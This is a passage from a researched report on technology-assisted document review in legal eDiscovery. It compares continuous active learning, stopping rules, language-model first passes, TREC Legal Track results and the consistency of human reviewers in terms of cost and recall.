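The pattern held beyond that category. With training ten times dearer, switching at the best moment saved an average of 36% on all of RCV1-v2 and 38% on the Bush emails, compared with continuous training on top-ranked documents. With equal costs, the continuous process was 10% to 20% cheaper than a two-phase review trained on uncertain documents. The 2014 result and this one are therefore compatible, since Cormack and Grossman tested the case in which the model predicts that CAL should win. (Neither side is disinterested. Cormack and Grossman own the CAL trademark, and Lewis worked for Reveal Data, which sells review software.)

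The best moment to switch also depends on the topic. For stories about Burma, which are rare but easy to recognise, a single training batch was enough when training was expensive. Bigger collections generally justify spending more on the classifier, because each training label improves the ranking of more documents.

These savings are upper limits, because the model assumes that people switch to the second phase at the best moment and stop exactly when they reach the target. In the simulations, as training became more expensive, there were fewer batches where switching kept the total within 10% of the lowest cost, and those batches came at different points for easy and hard topics. The penalty for stopping short also covers only the extra reading. It assumes that somebody notices the shortfall, but a team that wrongly believes it has reached 80% will not read anything more.

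### The cost of knowing when to stop

A team can check whether it has reached the target by labelling a random sample of the collection before the review starts, then tracking how many of the sample's positives the review finds. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that stopping as soon as 80% of them have been found ends the review too early on average, because the share found in the sample can reach 80% by chance before recall in the whole collection does. With a 50% target and ten sampled positives, average recall at the stopping point is about 45%.

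Their own rule guarantees 80% recall with 95% confidence. If the sample contains 14 positives, the review must continue until it has found all 14. At any point where recall is still below 80%, the chance of having found all of them is less than 0.8 to the power of 14, or 4.4%. With 13 it could be 5.5%, which is too high. Larger samples leave room for misses:

| Positives in the sample | Must be found before stopping | Share |
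| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 129 | 111 | 86% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A sample with only 14 positive documents takes little labelling but can make the review very long, because the last of the 14 may be an odd document near the bottom of the ranking. Lewis and colleagues simulated 100 samples of each size on a difficult category of news stories with 3% prevalence. In the worst case with 14 positives, the total came to 152,324 reviews in a collection of 160,882 stories. A sample with 129 positives minimised the worst-case total. Larger samples added more labelling than they saved in review.

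Lewis and colleagues count recall above the target as waste, whereas most earlier studies had treated it as a bonus. They do so because each extra point comes from low in the ranking, where reviewers must read the most documents to find each responsive one. A company that has promised to hand over 80% of its responsive documents may also not want to hand over 90%.

The figure of 129 positives comes from one category and would be a bad rule for rarer ones. At 3% prevalence, people have to label about 4,300 random documents to find 129 positives. At 1%, as in the email example, they would have to label about 12,900, nearly three times the 4,750 they read in the second pass. For news about Algeria, at 0.24%, each sampled positive came with about 410 negatives, and the smallest sample took the least total effort. The classifier found every Algerian story within 32 batches, so overshooting could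 not add much effort.

The smallest sample is also the most vulnerable to labelling errors. If a labeller wrongly marks one irrelevant document as positive, reviewers can't stop until they reach that document, however far down it ranks.

### Language models as the first pass

A classifier that ranks more positives near the top should leave reviewers less to read, but a more sophisticated model doesn't always rank better. Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, against logistic regression, a simple statistical method. On news stories, the best-tuned BERT cut review costs by 10% to 15% when training labels were expensive. On the Bush emails, review with BERT cost more than with logistic regression at every setting they tried, although most of those differences were not statistically significant. A BERT run took 18 hours on average, while all 178 logistic regression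 runs together took about an hour on one ordinary processor.

BERT still needed labelled examples, but the current tools work from a written prompt, which changes the cost structure again. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, the 2026 study by Cormack and Grossman, separates fixed costs from growing ones. The cost of human work in CAL depends mainly on the number of responsive documents. The costs of writing prompts and training S-CAL are fixed, whatever the size of the collection. S-CAL is a variant of CAL that learns from a fixed sample, in this case 2,000 labelled documents. It took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation.

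They could not work out what it cost to run the language model. Relativity, whose tool they studied, includes an allowance of AI "units" in its subscriptions and charges for use beyond it, but declined to tell them how large the allowance or the charge was. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can put its tool into a cost model like the one above.

Costs are easier to see when researchers call a language model directly. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) simulated the selection of papers for eight medical reviews of drug classes. The basic set-up used 324 tokens (words or parts of words) per paper. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, screening 10,000 papers would cost about $16. Adding information about uncertainty to every prompt raised token use by 28%. Another version sent 22% of the papers back to the model for a second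 decision, but no decisions changed. These figures exclude the cost of having people read the papers the model selected. Each paper needed only 264 tokens of input, and an email with attachments can be far longer.

### Prices in 2026

The best recent source on what lawyers pay is a small trade survey. Robinson (2026), in *A complete analysis of the Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, reports 47 responses collected between August and November 2026. Respondents picked price bands rather than giving exact figures. In the instalment on generative AI, Robinson compares the answers of those who priced both kinds of review per document:

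| Price of generative AI review compared with | Wholly lower band | Bands meet at 50 cents | Could not be ranked | Higher band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site attorney review (23 responses) | 18 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Remote attorney review (24 responses) | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Robinson found that 48.9% of respondents put the hourly rate for on-site attorney review above $40, and 29.8% put the remote rate above $40.

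The direction is believable, but the survey can't establish a market price because its respondents chose to take part and reported from memory or opinion, not from invoices. Robinson runs the company that publishes the survey and is also chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells the services it covers. People connected with both companies responded to the survey. Robinson discloses all of this. The article also warns that a price per document leaves out costs such as human quality checks and handling documents that the software cannot process.

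The hourly rates allow a rough check on the $1 per review used in the earlier examples. O'Halloran and colleagues put an average reviewer's speed at about 300 documents a day. At $40 an hour for eight hours, that comes to $1.07 per document. A reviewer would have to read 80 documents an hour to bring the cost down to 50 cents.

The total cost depends on how many documents each price applies to. Human reviewers in the second pass read only the 4,750 flagged emails, which costs about $5,000. A language model used as the first pass has to process all 100,000, which at 25 cents each would cost $25,000, five times as much as the human review. Above about 5 cents per document, the first pass costs more than the second. A language model can therefore be much cheaper per document than lawyers and still raise the total bill if it replaces a conventional classifier that costs almost nothing to run.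 It saves money more easily when it replaces human reading. Running a cheap classifier before the language model would reduce the bill, but it would add another step at which responsive emails can be missed.

### The reviewer who never errs

Most of these simulations use the same labels as both the reviewer's decisions and the gold standard, so the simulated reviewer is always right. This is a more serious weakness than uncertain prices. Yang and colleagues' cost of 80% recall is therefore the cost of showing reviewers 80% of the positives. Real reviewers would miss some of those, so end-to-end recall would be lower.

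The 2014 experiments are a partial exception. Cormack and Grossman took the simulated reviewer's labels from earlier reviews, and those labels had between 84% and 100% recall against a separate gold standard. Their results show that CAL can learn from a fallible reviewer. But they counted a responsive document as found once the reviewer had seen it, even if the reviewer rejected it, so the errors affected the training but not the reported recall. The simulated reviewer also always gave the same document the same label. Cormack and Grossman point out that the order of the documents and the proportion that are responsive influence real reviewers. They suspect this would favour CAL, which shows reviewers many responsive documents early, but they did not test it.

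Allowing for reviewer error changes the cost as well as the recall. To keep 80% of all positives, reviewers with 85% recall must see 94% of them (0.80/0.85). The first pass must therefore go well past where the simulated review stopped, into the part of the ranking where each new positive costs the most to find.

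## Controlled tests against full human review

Comparing the two-pass design with full human review requires real reviewers and an answer key that does not simply repeat their decisions. TREC's Legal Track, which ran from 2006 to 2011, came closest to providing both. In its interactive task, teams from companies and universities received a mock legal complaint, some document requests and a large collection of real documents. Their goal was to find every responsive document and nothing else, using any mix of software and people. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as responsive and answered the teams' questions.

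*Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, describes the 2008 collection of 6,910,192 documents, which tobacco companies had released under a legal settlement. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that H5, a legal search firm in San Francisco, examined only 7,992 of these documents and reached 62.4% recall at 81.0% precision.

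That result was impressive but unfiltered. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* that the best run on one of the 2008 requests returned 608,807 documents, with an F1 of 0.71, which matches H5's. People can have read barely 1% of the documents the team submitted. Responsive documents were also not rare, making up about 11% of the collection for that request.

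### How TREC built the 2009 answer key

In 2009, the organisers switched to emails and their attachments from about 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Eleven teams submitted 24 sets of results for seven requests. Each team could normally consult the Topic Authority for up to ten hours per request.

Nobody could label the whole collection, so the organisers scored the teams on samples:

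1. They grouped the emails by which teams had returned them. Four teams made 16 groups, ranging from emails that every team had returned to emails that none had.
2. They drew a random sample from each group, sampling the huge "no team" group much more thinly. For request 201, they took 802 of the 6,063 emails that at least one team had returned and 1,927 of the other 562,971.
3. Assessors labelled the sampled emails and attachments. Volunteers, mostly law students, handled four requests, and professional review firms handled three.
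4. The teams saw these labels and could appeal against any of them. The Topic Authority's ruling was final, and labels that nobody appealed stood.
5. The organisers weighted each sampled email by the number of emails it represented and estimated every team's recall and precision.

The weighting makes the results very sensitive to mistakes in the "no team" group. For request 201, each email sampled from that group represented about 292 emails. If assessors wrongly marked ten sampled emails responsive, the estimate would rise by about 2,900 responsive emails that every team had apparently missed. The organisers' final estimate for the whole collection was 1,524 responsive emails.

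Errors like these greatly affected the published scores. The best teams' estimated recall on four requests was below 20% before appeals and about 80% afterwards. Cormack and Grossman (2017) argue in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that an ordinary rate of human error is enough to explain the change, because the samples represented more than 700,000 irrelevant documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* that teams appealed 2,976 of the 49,285 labels, about 6%, and that the Topic Authorities overturned 89% of the appealed labels.

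### What H5 and Waterloo did

H5 took one request, on the destruction of documents. Its staff used 500 of their 600 minutes with the Topic Authority to establish what the request covered. They then wrote many narrow queries that might each catch only a few documents, nearly all of them responsive. They sampled the results and revised the queries until the results were accurate enough. H5 reviewed 20,000 documents in the process but declined to disclose how many hours the work took.

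H5 aimed for precision in each query and relied on using many queries for recall. It contrasted this method with starting from broad keywords that bring in many false positives. The method is almost the reverse of flagging broadly and filtering afterwards, so its success is weak evidence for that approach.

The University of Waterloo's entry is much closer to the two-pass design. Cormack and Mojdeh's *Machine Learning for Information Retrieval* describes how they adapted spam-filtering software that treated each document as a sequence of bytes. For their four requests, they first searched the collection and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. The software learned from those judgements and ranked the rest. They then read about 50,000 of the highest-ranked documents at roughly three seconds each, returning to searching when they learned something new. Finally, they estimated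 how the density of responsive documents declined as the score fell and chose a cutoff to maximise F1.

A person looked at every document before Waterloo submitted it. The work took about 118 hours, or 30 per request. Oard and Webber report that earlier TREC assessors reviewed 24.7 documents an hour, and at that rate 118 hours would have covered fewer than 3,000 documents.

### The comparison, request by request

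Grossman and Cormack estimated how well a full human review of the Enron emails would have done, because no one carried one out. They took the assessors' original labels, before any appeals, scaled them up to the whole collection, and scored them against the same final answer key used to score the teams.

| Request | Team | Documents people reviewed | Recall: team | Recall: human review | Precision: team | Precision: human review |
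| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 201: prepaid commodity deals | Waterloo | 6,145 | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202: deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 12,646 | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203: financial forecasts | Waterloo | 4,369 | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204: destruction of documents | H5 | 20,000 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207: football and gambling | Waterloo | 34,446 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
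| Average | | 15,521 | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams had people review 1.9% of the collection on average. The teams' advantage over the reviewers in precision was large and statistically significant on four of the five requests. Their advantage in average recall was not significant, and it came entirely from requests 203 and 204, where the teams found at least twice as many relevant documents as the reviewers. On the other three requests, the reviewers averaged 78% recall and the teams 74%.

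Low prevalence explains why the reviewers' precision on request 201 was only 5.0%. About 0.3% of the emails were responsive, so reviewers with 75.6% recall would have 5% precision if they wrongly accepted just under 4% of the irrelevant emails. A first pass that removes most of the irrelevant emails gives reviewers far fewer chances to make that mistake.

The average reviewer recall of 59.3% comes from samples with a higher proportion of responsive documents than the collection. Grossman and Cormack suspect that reviewers would have done worse on the whole collection because of boredom and fatigue. But their 2017 paper cites evidence that reviewers who see a higher proportion of relevant documents may be less likely to call any one of them relevant, which could mean that they would have done better on the whole collection.

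### Why the reviewers missed documents

Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents from requests 204 and 207 that professional reviewers had rejected, but that the team and the Topic Authority had both called responsive. They sorted the mistakes into three kinds:

| Kind of mistake | Request 204 | Request 207 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inarguable: responsive on any reasonable reading | 98 | 39 | 65% |
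| Interpretive: responsive under the Topic Authority's guidelines | 56 | 11 | 31% |
| Arguable: informed people could disagree | 6 | 1 | 4% |

One of the inarguable misses was an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". Another asked a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football. The interpretive misses included automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full. These asked the user to delete unwanted items, and the Topic Authority counted them as being about document destruction.

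The follow-up in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* covered overturned labels from all seven requests. Grossman and Cormack judged the Topic Authority to be clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and found only about 5% arguable, although they had expected most of the documents to be borderline. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), other researchers have concluded that relevance judgements are inherently fuzzy and that human error is only part of the explanation.

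Grossman and Cormack were hardly neutral judges of these mistakes, because Grossman had been the Topic Authority for request 204 and Cormack had led the Waterloo entry on request 207. Cormack later questioned ten of Grossman's rulings. When she judged those documents again without seeing her earlier decisions, only five of her new rulings clearly matched the old ones. The ten documents were the most doubtful cases, so this result does not measure her general consistency, but it shows that the answer key contained some debatable rulings.

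### The other teams

Grossman and Cormack chose H5 and Waterloo because these teams had the best results on their requests. To allow for this selection, they multiplied their p-values by 11, the number of teams, and the significant differences remained significant. The correction accounts for the chance that one of the eleven teams did well by luck, but the two chosen teams are still not representative of the rest.

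Hedin and colleagues published scores for everyone. Setting the other teams' results on the same five requests beside the estimates for human review gives a much less flattering picture of the technology:

| Request | Human review: recall / precision | Other teams: recall / precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 201 | 75.6% / 5.0% | 48.9% / 21.5%; 20.4% / 69.0%; 16.7% / 11.7% |
| 202 | 79.9% / 26.7% | 57.9% / 66.4% |
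| 203 | 25.2% / 12.5% | 59.2% / 11.1%; 17.5% / 89.5%; 2.9% / 61.3% |
| 204 | 36.9% / 25.5% | 30.5% / 7.7%; 19.8% / 16.9% |
| 207 | 79.0% / 89.0% | 76.8% / 83.4%; 53.8% / 18.3%; 48.3% / 72.5% |

Eleven of these twelve results had lower recall than the human reviewers. Six had a higher F1 than the reviewers and six had a lower one. The 2009 data therefore support the claim that a team reading a small fraction of the documents can be more accurate than reviewers reading all of them, but not the claim that any classifier followed by review will beat human reviewers.

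The two lowest recall results for request 203 came from one company, ZL Technologies, which tried its method with and without first narrowing the collection to certain employees' mailboxes. Narrowing it cut recall from 17.5% to 2.9%, an extreme example of how much an extra filter before the classifier can reduce recall.

### Did the appeals favour the winners?

H5 appealed 234 of the 240 assessors' labels it disagreed with, and Waterloo appealed 473 of 497 on request 201. Several teams appealed none. Across the runs, the share of disagreements a team appealed correlated strongly with the improvement in its F1 score, as a fraction of the improvement possible (r = 0.86). Some of the gap between the winners and the rest may therefore come from the effort they put into appeals. Another explanation, from Hedin and colleagues, is that a team with a good grasp of what the Topic Authority wanted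 would both search and appeal well. The organisers considered the final scores unreliable on request 206, where teams made little use of appeals.

The procedure was also one-sided. Teams gave written reasons for their appeals to the Topic Authority, a lawyer who had already spent time advising them, and nobody argued for the assessors. Critics complained that the Topic Authorities did not rule blind. But when a team failed to appeal against a wrong label, the reviewer was scored as right and the team as wrong. Grossman and Cormack found a few such cases. They also point out that the assessors had detailed written guidelines, including the names of the relevant transactions for request 202, which the teams had to work out for themselves.

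The people involved had overlapping roles. Cormack's team produced four of the five winning results, and Grossman's rulings set the standard for the fifth. Bruce Hedin, a track coordinator, worked for H5, but he took no part in its entry and communicated with H5 about TREC only through the channels open to every team.

In an earlier comparison, changing the answer key affected measured recall far more than changing from people to software did. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two human teams and two technology companies re-review documents from the antitrust investigation of Verizon's merger with MCI. Scored against the documents Verizon had originally produced, the human teams had 48.8% and 52.9% recall and the technology companies 45.8% and 52.7%. The technology companies had somewhat better precision. When Grossman and Cormack rescored the human teams against a key in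 which a senior lawyer had settled disagreements between them, the teams' recall rose to 77.1% and 83.6%. That key favours the teams because it counted them as correct whenever they agreed.

### Old tools and newer tests

The software from 2009 is now outdated, and H5's method was a trade secret that outsiders could not repeat. In 2020, Grossman and Cormack complained that many vendors had relabelled existing products as TAR and cited the 2011 study as evidence that those products worked. They then knew of no independent evaluation of the commercial products that claimed to resemble CAL.

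The official overview of the 2011 track, which CloudNine quotes, concluded that several teams between 2008 and 2011 had achieved recall about as high as the evaluation could reasonably measure. A 2016 test weakens some critics' objection that Waterloo's success came from exceptional skill or effort. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) report in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* that a fully automatic method of choosing documents scored 0.71, while two efforts with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. The score is the value at which recall and precision are equal.

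In 2017, Cormack and Grossman addressed some of the other objections by using old judgements that nobody could change through appeals. The collection, from TREC's 1995 evaluation, had 567,528 documents and 49 search topics. Three assessors had independently judged documents for each topic. One assessor's labels served as the gold standard, another's as the reviewer's decisions and the third's as a second opinion. The software was a version of CAL with an automatic stopping rule.

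| Method | Documents read per topic | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full human review | 567,528 | 57% | 69% |
| CAL, counting every document shown to the reviewer | 22,911 | 94% | 6% |
| CAL, counting only documents the reviewer kept | 22,911 | 55% | 81% |
| CAL, with a second opinion on disagreements | 23,662 | 64% | 82% |

The first pass found 94% of the relevant documents, but the reviewer's decisions reduced recall to 55%. By the gold standard, the reviewer wrongly rejected about two in five of the relevant documents the first pass had found. Even so, the result was almost as complete as full human review and more precise, and it required only 4% of the reading.

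A second opinion on selected documents recovered part of the loss, raising recall by nine percentage points with only about 750 extra readings per topic. The software located the point in the ranking beyond which few new relevant documents appeared. A second assessor then decided the cases where the reviewer had rejected a document ranked above that point or accepted one ranked below it. This did not require the second assessor to be more accurate than the first, as long as they were right more often than wrong.

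These are still simulations. The assessors had judged only 13,435 of the documents, and the rest counted as irrelevant. The simulated reviewers could not produce false positives on those unjudged documents, so the precision figures for human review are probably too high.

The same study used 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration, all of which Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed. At least two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier labels, and later still he settled the 901 disagreements between his two sets of labels. Measured against the resulting labels, his original review averaged 95% recall and 83% precision over three classification tasks. CAL with second opinions averaged 93% recall and 88% precision, and the difference in recall was not significant.

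The saving in labour depended heavily on prevalence. The CAL process needed 40,522 readings instead of 401,960 to find emails about the Virginia Tech shooting, which made up about 5% of the collection. Finding archival records took 332,410 readings instead of 381,819, a saving of only 13%, because Christman had classed 38% of those emails as archival.

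## How reliable the human second pass is

In Cormack and Grossman's 2017 simulation, human review cut recall from 94% to 55%, because one assessor rejected many documents that another had called relevant. Researchers measure such disagreement by having people judge the same documents twice and calculating the overlap, which is the number of documents judged relevant both times divided by the number judged relevant at least once. Overlap ignores documents rejected both times, so two reviewers who each pick a different 1% of a collection have zero overlap even though they agree on 98% of it.

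Suppose two reviewers label equally many documents positive, and each finds a share r of the other's positives. Then:

overlap = r / (2 − r)

An overlap of 50% means that each reviewer finds two-thirds of the other's positives. It does not show who is right about the rest.

Measured overlap varies widely with who does the two readings. The tasks differed, so only the broad pattern is comparable:

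| Readings compared | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| One TREC assessor judging two near-identical documents | 81% to 85% |
| One archivist, at least two years apart | 60% to 81% |
| Different professional TREC assessors | 42% to 49% |
| Two teams re-reviewing Verizon's documents | 28% |
| Either team and Verizon's original reviewers | 16% |

### Different readers

The TREC figures for different assessors come from the 1995 collection that Cormack and Grossman later used. Each search topic had three assessors, including the person who wrote it. Scored against the topic writers, the other assessors had 52.8% and 61.8% recall. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain these figures, because most of the assessors were former analysts at the US National Security Agency. Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), concluded that the practical upper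 limit for a search system is about 65% recall at 65% precision, since people agree with one another at about that level.

Voorhees also found that changing the assessor barely altered the ranking of search systems, a result that *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) traces through studies back to 1968. This reassures researchers comparing systems, but is less helpful to a company that has to show it found 75% of its responsive documents.

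The lowest overlaps come from Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot's *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), which studied the Verizon merger documents. Verizon's 225 lawyers had reviewed 1.6 million items over four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each re-read a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two companies also ran their software on the wider collection.

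| | Share called responsive | Share of the original responsive documents found | Overlap with the original review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original lawyers (sample) | 9.8% | | |
| Team A | 24.2% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| Team B | 28.8% | 53.9% | 15.8% |
| Software C | 16.0% | 45.8% | 20.5% |
| Software D | 16.9% | 52.7% | 23.3% |

(For Team B, Grossman and Cormack printed 52.9%, but the original counts, 263 of 488, give 53.9%.)

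Some of the disagreement was about how broadly to read the request. Team A called two and a half times as many documents responsive as the original lawyers had, so their overlap could not have exceeded 40% even if Team A had found everything the lawyers produced. But Team A missed half of those documents, so breadth was not the only difference. The two teams had similar standards and still overlapped by only 28.1%.

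Roitblat and colleagues found that software agreed with the original review at least as well as a new human team did, although one company had used the re-review teams' settled labels to build its classifications. The result is weak evidence about accuracy, because nobody knew whether the original lawyers had been right.

Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the three researchers, settled the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed, calling only about a quarter of them responsive. When Grossman and Cormack used the settled labels as the gold standard, the teams' precision rose from below 20% to 61% and 56%, and their recall also rose sharply, though no reviewer had changed a decision. The settled labels agreed with Verizon's original production on 79.8% of all documents, compared with 75.6% for Team A and 72.0% for Team B, and overlapped with it by 17.6%. But under the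 settled labels, 272 of the 488 documents Verizon had produced were still not responsive.

### The same reader twice

A single expert is more consistent than a team, but still not perfectly consistent. When Roger Christman, the Virginia state archivist, re-read a sample of Governor Kaine's emails, his new labels overlapped with his old ones by 80.6% for emails about the Virginia Tech shooting, 64.2% for restricted records and 60.2% for archival records. Cormack and Grossman's software, trained on his first labels, overlapped with them by 79.1%, 67.9% and 70.2%. For restricted and archival records, the software matched his first labels more closely than his own second reading did. After settling the cases where his two readings differed, he called it "a challenging review", which suggests that many of those cases were hard to classify rather than careless slips.

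Even experienced reviewers can classify the same document inconsistently. e-Discovery Team's *A Modest Contribution to the Science of Search* (2013) describes a partner in an employment law firm, with 33 years' experience of document review, who twice searched the same 699,082 Enron documents for material on involuntary dismissals and classified some of them differently the second time.

People sometimes contradict themselves even within a single task. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) compared the labels given to near-identical documents in TREC collections, such as newswire stories sent out twice. Among pairs in which the assessor had called at least one copy relevant, 15% to 19% had conflicting labels. Conflicts were more common when the assessor had judged more documents between the two copies.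 In one collection, an average of 133 documents separated conflicting copies, compared with 32 for consistent ones. This difference was statistically significant in three of the five collections. Assessors may have forgotten their criteria or gradually changed them.

### The dispute over review after predictive coding

These studies show that people disagree, but they don't show whether human review improves a classifier's output. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) used data from a real case they called Project A to argue that lawyers should review the output. The case began with more than 10 million documents. They set a classifier's threshold for 75% recall, and first-level reviewers read the documents that scored above it. Subject-matter experts then re-read a random sample of 1,602 of those documents without seeing the reviewers' decisions.

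Keeling and colleagues (2020) reported that human review had raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.67 percentage points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, replied that the figures were wrong. The experts had found 57 responsive documents among those the reviewers rejected, or 3.6% of the sample, and subtracting that from 100% gives 96.4%. But wrongly rejected documents reduce recall. Precision depends on how many irrelevant documents the reviewers kept, which the 2020 article did not report.

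Grossman and Cormack inferred the missing count from other figures in the article. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, then acknowledged the error and published the full results:

| | Experts: responsive | Experts: not responsive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers kept | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| Reviewers rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

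The corrected gain in precision is about half the original claim:

| | Precision: classifier alone | Precision: with review | Recall: classifier alone | Recall: with review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeling and colleagues, 2020 | 80.7% | 96.4% | 75% | 72.3% |
| Grossman and Cormack, 2021 | 80.7% | 89.3% | 75% | 71.7% |
| Keeling and colleagues, 2021 | 77.8% | 86.0% | 75% | 71.6% |

Keeling and colleagues' best argument is that, in a production of millions of documents, an eight-point gain in precision meant that reviewers held back hundreds of thousands of irrelevant documents. Some of those might have contained trade secrets, health information or evidence of an unrelated liability. A classifier trained to recognise responsive documents does not prevent the disclosure of sensitive documents that it flags.

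Grossman and Cormack's best argument is that the data show an ordinary trade of recall for precision, not human superiority. Both methods used the classifier, so the experiment did not test full human review. They also objected that it covered a single case and reported no confidence intervals. The single case is the more serious weakness, because with 1,602 documents the sampling error on each precision figure is about two percentage points either way, too small to explain the gain.

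Neither side calculated whether the review was worthwhile, but the full results make it possible to do so. The reviewers correctly removed 161 irrelevant documents and wrongly removed 57 responsive ones, so the review was worthwhile only if wrongly producing a document costs more than about 35% as much as missing one. At the prices used in the three-zone example ($20 for a wrongly accepted document, $50 for a miss and $1 for a review), reviewing the sample would have prevented $3,220 of errors, caused $2,850 of new ones and cost $1,602, for a net loss of $1,232. The review would have been worthwhile if even a few of the irrelevant documents were highly sensitive, or if lawyers had to read everything for privilege anyway.

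Reviewer recall was 95% in Project A, far above the 59% average that Grossman and Cormack estimated for the TREC 2009 reviewers. The experts who checked the work had also written the review guidelines, so reviewers and checkers applied the same definition of relevance. The documents were probably easier too, because a threshold set for 75% recall leaves out many of the doubtful ones. A first pass set for 95% recall would have sent those to the reviewers too.

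Keeling and colleagues added that the whole production had an estimated recall of 92.7%, partly because the company also had to produce attachments and other documents related to the flagged ones. They calculated the number of responsive documents found by subtracting those estimated to remain outside the review from the estimated total. This method appears to count responsive documents as found even if reviewers rejected them. At the error rate in the sample, reviewers would have rejected about 118,000 responsive documents, and subtracting these as well would lower the estimated recall to about 89%.

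They also argued that software is poor at finding the documents that matter most. Of 1,015 documents that became deposition exhibits, 425 scored below 90 out of 100, though half scored above 95. But the classifier had learned to recognise responsiveness, not importance, and the analysis did not test how many important documents human reviewers would have missed.

### Why reviewers reject true positives

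The best-known explanation comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. If document reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss a larger share of the responsive documents in a long queue that contained few of them.

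Experiments on documents have not confirmed this. In *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, Jethani (2011) had people judge document sets that were 10%, 50% or 90% relevant. They made the most mistakes at 90%, with no significant difference between 10% and 50%. The experiment did not test 1% prevalence, where the effect in visual search is large.

Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found the opposite effect. They placed the same documents in different review sets. Assessors called 42% of these documents relevant when the surrounding documents had been chosen as likely to be relevant, but 54% when the surrounding documents were random or ones the classifier was unsure about. A classifier that fills the queue with strong candidates may therefore make reviewers stricter. Although this was a laboratory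 study, it is better evidence about the second pass than the luggage experiment.

Document order also affects assessors' judgments. In one web collection, Scholer and colleagues found that assessors called 42% of documents relevant immediately after a relevant one, compared with 20% overall. Relevant documents may have been stored together, but when an assessor had given two copies of a document conflicting labels, the second copy's label also tended to match that of the document judged just before it. This suggests that each judgment influences the next. Because CAL shows the documents most likely to be responsive first, this influence could lead people to reject the few responsive documents near the end of a review.

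A ranked queue may also help, because it puts similar documents close together. Scholer and colleagues compared the standard TREC labels for one year with labels from assessors who had searched for documents and judged ranked results. The rate of conflicting labels was 16% in the standard set and 8% in the set from ranked results.

Fatigue is a plausible cause, but none of these studies isolated its effect. Verizon's original review ran for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and Roitblat and colleagues thought fatigue and inattention almost certain, but they measured neither. Reviewers were less consistent when more documents separated two copies of a document, which could reflect fatigue, forgetting or a change in criteria.

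In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured errors in a similar task, choosing papers for reviews of medical evidence. Across 329,332 decisions by 86 reviewers, they found an error rate of 10.8%. This rate includes both suitable papers that a reviewer rejected and papers that a reviewer let through on the abstract but that failed at a later stage, so it is not a miss rate. It also leaves out suitable papers that both reviewers rejected, because those papers never reached the final list and the decisions counted as correct.

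Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's label, is another explanation borrowed from a different field. In the classic experiments, people monitored simulated flight instruments with an automated aid and tended to overlook problems that the aid failed to report. In document review, the effect would depend on what the reviewer sees. Reviewers who know that software has flagged a document should be more inclined to keep it, which would raise their recall but let through more false positives. A low score beside a document could have the reverse effect.

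Project A fits the first pattern, since its reviewers kept 95% of the responsive documents but also 55% of the irrelevant ones. Lenient guidelines or borderline documents would also produce these figures, and no comparison group read the documents without knowing that software had selected them. In Vinjumur's small experiment, on-screen cues did change lawyers' decisions about privilege, but the cues gave facts about the people in an email rather than a classifier's prediction.

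### A second look at doubtful decisions

In the quality check that Cormack and Grossman tested, a second reader makes the final decision wherever the first reader's judgment conflicts with the software's ranking. To turn the ranking into yes/no decisions, the software plots the number of relevant documents found against the number reviewed. The curve climbs steeply, then flattens after a bend called the knee. The software treats every document ranked before the knee as relevant and every reviewed document after it as not relevant.

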